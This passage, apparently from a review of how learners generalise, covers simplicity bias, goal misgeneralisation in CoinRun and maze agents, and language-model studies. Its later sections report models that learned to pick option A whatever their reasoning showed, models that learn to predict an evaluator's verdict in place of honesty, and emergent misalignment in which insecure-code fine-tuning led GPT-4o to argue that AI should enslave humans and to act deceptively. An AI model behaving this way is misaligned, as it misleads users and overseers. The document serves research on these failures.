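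The cue now supplies 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the output, or 90%. If it reverses after training, from 3 to −3, the output becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is nearly the opposite of the right answer, even though the intended feature has not changed. Adding a thousand training cases in which the cue is three times the intended feature would lead to the same weights. Recording the cue on a scale where its size was 0.1 would reduce its share of the output to about 1%. The choice of units therefore affects which rule the learner picks, just as the choice of language affects which rule has the shortest description.

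The training algorithm also affects which rule a learner picks. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, may reach a different solution. In this example, it uses only the cue if it always changes the weight with the steepest slope. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if engineers write each weight as the square of another number and start close to zero, gradient descent approaches the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of weights instead of the smallest sum of squared weights. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's steps by the size of its recent slopes, so here it would move both weights almost equally.

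| Method | Weights | Cue's share of the output | Output if the cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | (0.25, 0.25) | 75% | −0.5 |
| Gradient descent | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | −0.8 |
| Coordinate descent, steepest slope first | (0, 0.33) | 100% | −1 |
| Gradient descent on squared weights | (0, 0.33) | 100% | −1 |
| What the designers want | (1, 0) | 0% | 1 |

All five rows fit the training case perfectly, so a designer who looked only at the training error could not tell them apart. None of the four methods comes close to the last row.

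Classification differs because the usual loss approaches zero without reaching it, and the weights grow forever. Only their direction affects which class the system chooses. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that, for linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly, this direction converges to the *maximum-margin separator*, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training cases. As the weights grow, the loss on distant cases shrinks fastest, so the nearest ones come to determine the slope of the loss.

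The direction converges very slowly. After *t* steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, but the error in the direction is usually proportional to 1/log *t*, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that error. A classifier can therefore keep changing its predictions on new cases long after it stops making training errors. In the two-feature example, the maximum-margin weights are again in the ratio 1 to 3, and reversing the cue flips the predicted class.

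### Why random networks already favour simple functions

A deep network is far from linear, and it has another source of preference that exists before training. Its weights start out random. Many different settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions come up much more often than others. A simple function tends to need only a few weights in particular ranges, leaving the rest free to vary, while a complicated one constrains many weights. Similarly, short computer programs are more likely to come up by chance than long ones. Typing random bits produces a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts on average, whatever bits follow it, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million.

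Training searches the same space of weights, so it is more likely to end up at a function that occupies a large part of that space. Wilson cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random, without gradient descent, until a setting fitted the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as normally trained ones.

Goldblum and colleagues found a bias towards simple sequences in language models. They generated binary sequences of length ten from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with random weights in place of trained ones. Sequences that repeat a short pattern appeared exponentially more often than irregular ones, and the trained GPT-2 had an even stronger bias towards them. GPT-3, its successor, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probability than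 smaller versions did.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this preference to test whether it explains generalisation. (Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation.) Their main network had ten layers and seven yes/no inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). They trained the network on 64 combinations and tested it on the other 64, which left 2⁶⁴ functions that fitted the training data perfectly. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. To weaken the preference for simplicity, they increased the spread of the random starting weights from 1 to 8.

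For each target function, the network was trained from 1,000 random starts. On simple targets, networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with a spread of 8, although both fitted the training data perfectly. A learner that chose at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance. On very complex targets, every learner did badly.

Mingard and colleagues explain the difference by counting functions. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a learner without a strong preference for simplicity almost always picks a complex one. With a spread of 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels this growth and makes an untrained network about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but that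 isn't enough to offset the number of complex ones.

They also tried discarding every function above a complexity limit. Raising the limit past the target's complexity hardly affected the network with a spread of 1, but it steadily increased the random chooser's errors. The network's preference for simple functions was strong enough to make the limit almost redundant. It could also be too strong, since this network usually settled on a function simpler than the target.

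This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps a network generalise, because the experiment changed the preference and measured the effect. The evidence is weaker for larger problems. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, a wider spread of starting weights again led to more errors, but the full probability calculation was not feasible. Mingard and colleagues were trying to explain why networks generalise at all, and they suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the optimiser adds.

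### Tasks where simplicity is the wrong preference

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues looked for tasks on which a preference other than simplicity works better. They changed the *activation function*, the curve that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and earlier work had found that it contributes greatly to networks' preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues had a program design the curve by adjusting about 50 points on it. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data.

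For classifying images, the new curves barely helped, and those that started from ReLU turned into something very like GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Other tasks benefited from more complex functions:

- In regression, where the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, accuracy clearly improved.
- On 16 sets of tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly.
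- On arithmetic tasks such as addition that wraps round at 27, networks often memorise the training cases long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. Learned curves nearly eliminated it, and the network learned about ten times faster.

Their fourth case was shortcut learning. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either one was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. On test images where only the photograph was informative, it had chance accuracy of 10%. A curve designed for the photographs shifted the network only partly towards them, and with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.

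So designers can choose the preference, at least in small networks like these. But to design the curve for photographs, Teney and colleagues needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Somebody had to decide which feature the network should use and collect examples that separated it from the other. The designers of the file system could have done the same with one example of an oral request from an owner.

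### Soft preferences or hard limits

Wilson argues that designers should generally use preferences, which he calls *soft inductive biases*, instead of restrictions, which he describes as unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Real data rarely fit an assumption exactly. A learner restricted to a strict symmetry cannot represent the exceptions, but one that prefers the symmetry can learn them from the data. He cites work on networks with a soft preference for symmetry. These networks often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in when the symmetry was exact, and much better when it was approximate or absent.

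Goldblum and colleagues argue more broadly that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can work on very different problems. They proved their own version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that for almost every large set of random labels, no classifier of limited size does noticeably better than chance. To show how widely a general preference applies to real data, they turned tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into images with one pixel per column and gave them to a convolutional network. The network generalised well even though its built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels made no sense for these images. They also combined a small image network with a large one and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large data sets, whereas each network alone did well on only one kind.

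This argument is persuasive for learning facts about the world, although "unnecessary" is too strong. Brehmer and colleagues found that building in an exact symmetry still halved the error with practically unlimited data.

This flexibility is less desirable when the preference expresses a value, because enough data can override any soft preference. In the example with noisy clerks, four contrary decisions overcame a prior ratio of 1,024 to 1. A college might prefer scoring rules that never mark applicants down for good grades. If it expresses this preference only as a penalty in training, enough biased or noisy records will still produce a model that marks them down. Wang and Gupta's monotonicity constraint would hold regardless of the records. Soft preferences are therefore better suited to values that nobody can state exactly or that have legitimate exceptions, but designers then depend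 on the data not outweighing the preference.

They also depend on the preference favouring what they want, which the usual measures of simplicity do not ensure. Description length depends on a language and a rule, the norm of the weights depends on how somebody scaled the features, and the probability of a function in a random network depends on the architecture and the spread of the starting weights. These are all facts about the learner and its data, not about what the designers want. Suppose the designers of the two-feature system discover that they mixed up the columns and that the feature they care about is the one of size 3. Gradient descent from zero still returns (0.1, 0.3), so the system still gets 90% of its output from the feature of size 3, which is now the intended one.

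## When several goals fit the training equally well

In the two-feature example, gradient descent led the learner to rely partly on the intended feature and partly on a coincidental cue. Agents that learn from reward can face the same kind of underspecification when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*.

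### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward.

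The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The agent's behaviour fits both "go right" and "go to the wall". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So although the reward was correct, the agent had learned to go right while its critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and neither was the intended goal.

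When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often, and adding more such levels increased this further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location.

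Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a program that made random rightward moves and jumps. That program collected it in 55.50% because the coin was often on its path.

### The same training, different results

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze where the goal was a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, which is more arbitrary than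 a bias towards colour over shape. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights, could change the preference.

Ordinary classifiers have the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On standard test images, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a classifier's accuracy on the standard images was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a system for detecting eye disease when it received images from a type of camera absent from its training.

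### Mazes with coloured shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history predicts its later preferences. Their agents moved through small mazes, each containing a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step incurred a penalty of 0.1.

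Each goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of these 12 combinations. They then trained separate copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals. That added 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108.

For the tests, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

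The 108 agents had only ever seen one object at a time, so nothing in their training required their choices between objects to be consistent. To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose an agent picks A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1, and B over C equally often. The difference between A and C is then 2, so the agent should pick A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, the agent reached the object with the higher score more often. This figure leaves out near-ties and is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had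 trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

The agents' choices were therefore orderly even in situations far from their training. A network that simply reacts more strongly to some colours and shapes than to others would make equally orderly choices, so the result doesn't show that the agents deliberate.

### What the agents came to prefer

Shape generally outweighed colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly favoured crosses over red objects. Diamonds were an exception. An agent trained on red diamonds strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Black, which was the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature in the agents' training.

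Brown and Young connect this result with earlier evidence that convolutional networks favour shape. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues' agents also used convolutional networks and preferred the yellow gem. A network's preference seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours and how they appear in its input.

Agents often kept preferences from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.

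Existing preferences could also inhibit new ones. When an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. This is probably because it already approached red objects, so it could collect the new reward without learning much about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation. Agents' rewards often dropped when the goal changed, but some agents had no drop because the new goal contained a feature they already pursued.

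The order of training mattered for the same reason. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates an agent's training with a very small model in place of the network. It has four steps:

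1. **Describe the agent with ten numbers.** These *latent variables*, *w*, replace the network's 4.8 million weights. An object's value to the agent is *v* = *φ* · *Sw*, where *φ* lists the object's colour and shape. The matrix *S* determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others.
2. **Simulate each training stage.** The simulated agent reaches the goal with probability *p* = exp(*v*) / (1 + exp(*v*)). The program adjusts *w* over 100 steps of gradient ascent to increase *p* + τ*h*(*p*). The entropy *h*(*p*) is largest when *p* is one half, so the second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If there is another stage, it starts from the *w* that the previous one produced.
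3. **Predict the choices.** In a maze with objects *a* and *b*, the probabilities of reaching *a*, *b* and neither are in the ratio exp(*v*ₐ) : exp(*v*_b) : 1.
4. **Score the predictions.** The program compares these probabilities with the agent's observed frequencies by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the two differ. It then adjusts *S*, τ and the starting value of *w* to reduce the average score. All 298 agents share the same 57 adjustable numbers.

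The method can be worked through by hand in a simple case. Brown and Young show that if the maze contains only the goal, a simulated stage ends when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 with their fitted τ. If training on one feature has no effect on the others, the goal's two features share the required increase in proportion to their strengths. The earlier two-feature learner divided its output between the intended feature and the cue in the same way. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. With all values starting at zero, these strengths give the following results:

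| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

In the second row, training on red diamonds gives red a value of about 0.8. When the goal changes to red crosses, red already supplies more than half of the required 1.43, and the cross shape gets only part of the remainder. The value of diamonds doesn't fall in the second stage, because no diamonds appear in it. The simulated agent ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, although its latest rewards all came from crosses.

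Brown and Young then tested the method on kinds of training they had not used to fit it. In one test, they fitted it only to one-stage agents and predicted the choices of two-stage agents. In another, they fitted it to agents trained without a second object and predicted the choices of agents trained with one. The table gives the average divergence, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without a second object, tested with one |
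|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

On both unseen kinds of training, the method's predictions had less than half the divergence of a uniform guess. Using only the last stage of training made the predictions clearly worse, which is good evidence that earlier stages matter. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference, so although order affects particular agents, it explains little of the overall variation.

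For the agents used in fitting, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. That fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young left out the chance of reaching neither object. Scores fitted separately to each agent's choices reached a divergence of 0.092, so a better theory of training could still improve the predictions considerably.

The experiment also used only one small network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Each agent had a single random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone could change an agent's preference. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. The method is also hard to apply elsewhere because they knew the relevant features, colours and shapes, in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of features for the situations that a language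 model encounters.

### When the answer is always A

Language models can also learn an unintended rule from correct rewards. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train ten open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A. Control models trained on the same questions with the position of the correct answer shuffled. The reward depended on the format and the chosen option, not the quality of the reasoning.

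On 135 new questions with shuffled answers, the control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, answered about 67% correctly. The version trained with the answer always at A chose A 99% of the time and answered about 26% correctly, close to chance. Llama 3.1-8B, a larger model from Meta, chose A 94% of the time after the same training. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, even though always choosing A would have earned them the same reward. So size alone doesn't determine which rule a model learns.

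Some models still worked out the right answer before choosing the wrong option. In one example, a model correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then chose A. A language model acting as a judge found this pattern in 66% of the affected Qwen2.5-3B's answers. A stricter check, which looked only at the final number in the reasoning, found it in 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but neither method found the pattern in more than 6% of the control model's answers. Like the CoinRun agent, the model had kept much of its ability, but its solution to the problem no longer determined which option it chose.

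The habit of choosing A also spread to other questions. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for its control version. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. The model evidently favoured option A rather than violence, but a user who saw only the first version of the question could easily have thought it favoured violence.

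Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers corrected some models more than others. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A. The results don't show how often ordinary training produces such habits, because they come from one deliberately obvious pattern and the tests outside mathematics were small.

### A correct reward is not enough

The rewards were correct in all of these failures. The coin was worth 10 points wherever it was, and every answer that Mishra and colleagues rewarded was correct. Checking the reward function or the answer key more carefully would therefore not have prevented these failures. Langosco and colleagues distinguish such failures from *reward misspecification*, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the system scores highly by doing it. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the reward it was trained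 on.

The errors came from narrow data combined with the learner's bias. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation needs both an environment varied enough to teach robust skills and an unintended goal that also fits the training. Both conditions are common in realistic tasks, so the researchers expect the outcome to depend mostly on whether the learner's biases favour the unintended goal. Brown and Young found that these biases include whatever the agent learned earlier. Designers who check only the latest training stage could therefore miss the source of a preference.

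More varied data can separate the goals, as the 2% of levels with moved coins did, but the designers have to know which ones to separate. This is especially hard when people or programs judge a system's answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that a system trained on such judgements may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of to be honest, even if every verdict in training is correct. Correct verdicts cannot separate the two goals, because the evaluator then approves the honest answer. The designers would need cases in which the evaluator is wrong and somebody else knows the right answer.

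## How pretraining shapes the values a language model infers

Brown and Young's agents carried preferences from one stage of training into the next, and a language model carries far more into fine-tuning. During *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and forms internal representations of many subjects, styles and kinds of speaker. When several rules fit the fine-tuning data, the model tends to adopt one that it can assemble from these representations. Patterns that were common in the pretraining data need smaller changes to the weights than patterns that were absent from it. Pretraining therefore gives the model a preference bias that comes from data.

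The earlier two-feature learner shows how this can work. Gradient descent takes it to the fitting weights nearest its starting point, and previous training could have set that starting point by teaching it to use mostly the intended feature or mostly the coincidental cue.

| Weights before training | Weights after training | Cue's share of the output | Output if the cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
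| (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | −0.8 |
| (0.9, 0) | (0.91, 0.03) | 9% | 0.82 |
| (0, 0.3) | (0.01, 0.33) | 99% | −0.98 |

The training case, the algorithm and the final loss are the same in all three rows. Only the starting weights differ, and they almost entirely determine how the learner behaves once the cue reverses. Large language models plausibly also tend towards the fit nearest their starting weights, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, but no theorem guarantees this.

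### Equal loss, different behaviour

Developers usually judge pretraining by the test loss, which measures how well a model predicts held-out text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the test loss leaves much of a language model's behaviour undetermined. It is an average over text from the training distribution, so it doesn't depend on how a model continues prompts that never occur there. Two models can therefore have the same loss and continue such a prompt in completely different ways.

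Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer trained on strings such as *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*. These strings obey two rules, that the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match and that no *a* follows a *b*. The prompt *abaa* already breaks the second rule, so nothing in the training data determines how to continue it, but a model can still obey the first rule by adding *bb*. The trained transformer obeyed the first rule on such prompts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained one never did. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, one on helpful examples and one on harmful ones. Both reached the same test loss as the original model, but they followed the first rule at very different rates.

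Few prompts have zero probability in real text, but the argument still works for rare prompts. If two models differ only on one prompt in a million, a loss difference of ten on that prompt changes the average loss by only 0.00001.

Models with the same loss can also respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers with equal pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. They describe inductive biases as "akin to a prior distribution over models", meaning that training reaches some of the equally good models more often than others. So a developer can't tell from pretraining loss alone which values each of two models would pick up from the same fine-tuning data.

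### Outdated bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for three passes over 208 examples. Each example asked for a bird species and answered with a name used in the 19th century but not today. The fine-tuned model then often answered questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was last correct in 1889.

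Other narrow data sets had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. A model's internal features are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. In the model trained on Israeli dishes, features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not. Selected experiments also worked on several open models, so the results are not specific to GPT-4.1.

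### Why a whole century and not just the birds?

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule. They compare three ways the model could behave, which they call personas, though a persona here can be a loose set of behaviours rather than one coherent character.

| Persona | Fit to the bird examples | Answers on other subjects | Support from earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant | very poor | modern | GPT-4.1's existing behaviour |
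| 19th century on every subject | good | 19th-century | many real and fictional speakers |
| 19th century only for birds | equally good | modern | probably no speakers at all |

The data quickly rule out the modern assistant. If it used an outdated name once in a hundred answers, the chance of 208 outdated names in a row would be 10⁻⁴¹⁶, small enough to outweigh any reasonable prior in its favour.

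The other two personas fit the bird examples equally well, so which one the model infers depends on the prior, however many such examples it sees. A modern answer to a question that isn't about birds would be evidence against the general persona, much as an example with the coin moved is evidence against "go right".

The explanation still needs a reason why the prior favours the general persona. A birds-only rule may need larger changes to the weights, even though it sounds easy to learn because every training prompt asked for a bird. Betley and colleagues cite earlier work in which Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models to give malicious medical advice. To fit the data equally well, a model that misbehaved only on medical questions needed a larger parameter norm than one that misbehaved generally.

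That would still not explain why the narrow rule is harder to learn. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by 19th-century speakers but none by speakers who sound 19th-century only when naming birds. It would therefore devote more of its capacity to representing 19th-century speakers. They also used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which probably limited how far the model could move from its existing representations.

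They offer this explanation after the fact and call parts of it speculation. They did not measure the norms in the bird experiment and do not claim to predict how a model will generalise from a new data set. The Israeli features fit the account well because they suggest that fine-tuning strengthened a broad representation the model already had. A stronger test would be to change the pretraining data and see whether the generalisation changes too. Developers attempt something close to this when they train a model on chosen documents to set its prior.

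### Insecure code

An earlier and better-known case concerns values more directly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On tasks unrelated to programming, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The paper's title has since become the usual name for broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training.

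In one of the study's controls, the training prompts gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The model still learned to write insecure code, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. The Bayesian account fits this result. A helpful assistant is unlikely to slip flaws into a customer's program, so examples of this favour a malicious persona. But a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a security class, so those examples don't favour a malicious persona over a helpful one.

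The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked as interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

### How well the finding has held up

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, ran a much larger replication. They compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code to separate the effect of the flaws from the general effects of fine-tuning. GPT-4o again became misaligned, with a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with only one seed.

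Other training data can have a stronger effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 data sets, including incorrect financial advice and deliberately sycophantic answers. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data, and scored each kind by the rise in its rate as a share of the largest possible rise. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers scored near zero.

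Some of that range may have other causes. Ministral lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The fine-tuning method left parts of most layers in Qwen3.8-27B untouched. Each model was trained only once on each data set. The lack of a relation with model size does not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the largest model here had 70 billion parameters.

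Insecure code was a weak trigger in these models. It produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but more detailed tests still showed a rise of 0.18 in discrimination, so the original questions can miss a real change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), by contrast, found the effect brittle. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the training answers differed in length.

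Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models had, on average, learned 93% of the coding task before a significant difference in alignment appeared. This is awkward for the simplest Bayesian account, because if the broad persona is the easier way to fit the data, it should appear at least as early as the narrow skill. The broad change might start early and be too small to detect at first, but that needs evidence.

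*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers some evidence, though from only one model with 14 billion parameters. The first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely, and slightly more so than a step on the same code presented as educational. However, a step on ordinary chat raised the likelihood at least as much. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%, so the well-known finding that an educational purpose reduces misalignment did not reproduce at this size.

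### Is it a persona?

Nadaf's main experiment tested whether the model contained something like a persona before fine-tuning. He had the model read identical replies after an instruction describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded the difference in its *activations*, the numbers its internal units compute as it processes text. The differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects. Blocking the directions they shared throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

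This suggests that fine-tuning draws on an existing structure. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented misalignment simply by preventing learning. Nadaf also started from a model already trained to follow instructions, so the structure may have come from that training rather than from pretraining.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general switch to an evil persona. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil answers across 12 combinations of model and data set. (A rank correlation compares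 two orderings, and is 1 if they match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.) A model instructed to act evil showed no such pattern. The −0.73 overstates how predictable the answers are, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model.

The format of the data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues took bad medical advice and conversations expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote both as small computer programs. They also rewrote the insecure code as advice. Across the three data sets, the code format led to 52.5% less misalignment on average than the conversational format with the same content.

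These results are evidence against a uniform change of character, but they are compatible with the looser personas of the bird-name study, which could be stronger in some contexts than in others. On both accounts, the cause is what the model represented before fine-tuning. A developer therefore cannot reliably predict the effects of training data from its wording, because the text does not show which other prompts the model represents as similar.

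### Does training one value bring others with it?

The training data discussed so far have been bad or odd. Developers also need to know how good values generalise, because they train models on many of them at once. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. Examples are "giving honest, constructive feedback on creative work" and helping with legal but risky choices without lecturing.

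Researchers trained separate copies of four open models, each copy on a single value, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example replies. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Public preference data covered only 49 of the values well enough for the second method, so the main comparison is limited to those.

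To test the models, Liu and colleagues generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a simple yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost. Another language model scored how well each response served a given value. Let *a* be a model's average score on value B before training on value A, and *a*′ its score afterwards. The transfer from A to B is then

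- (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises, and
- (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it closes half of the gap to 1, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5 because it loses half of the original value.

Training on one value also changed the others. In the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, preference training moved the trained value by an average of 0.33 and each other value by an average of 0.18, up or down. In the worst case, training on one value lowered another by 0.79.

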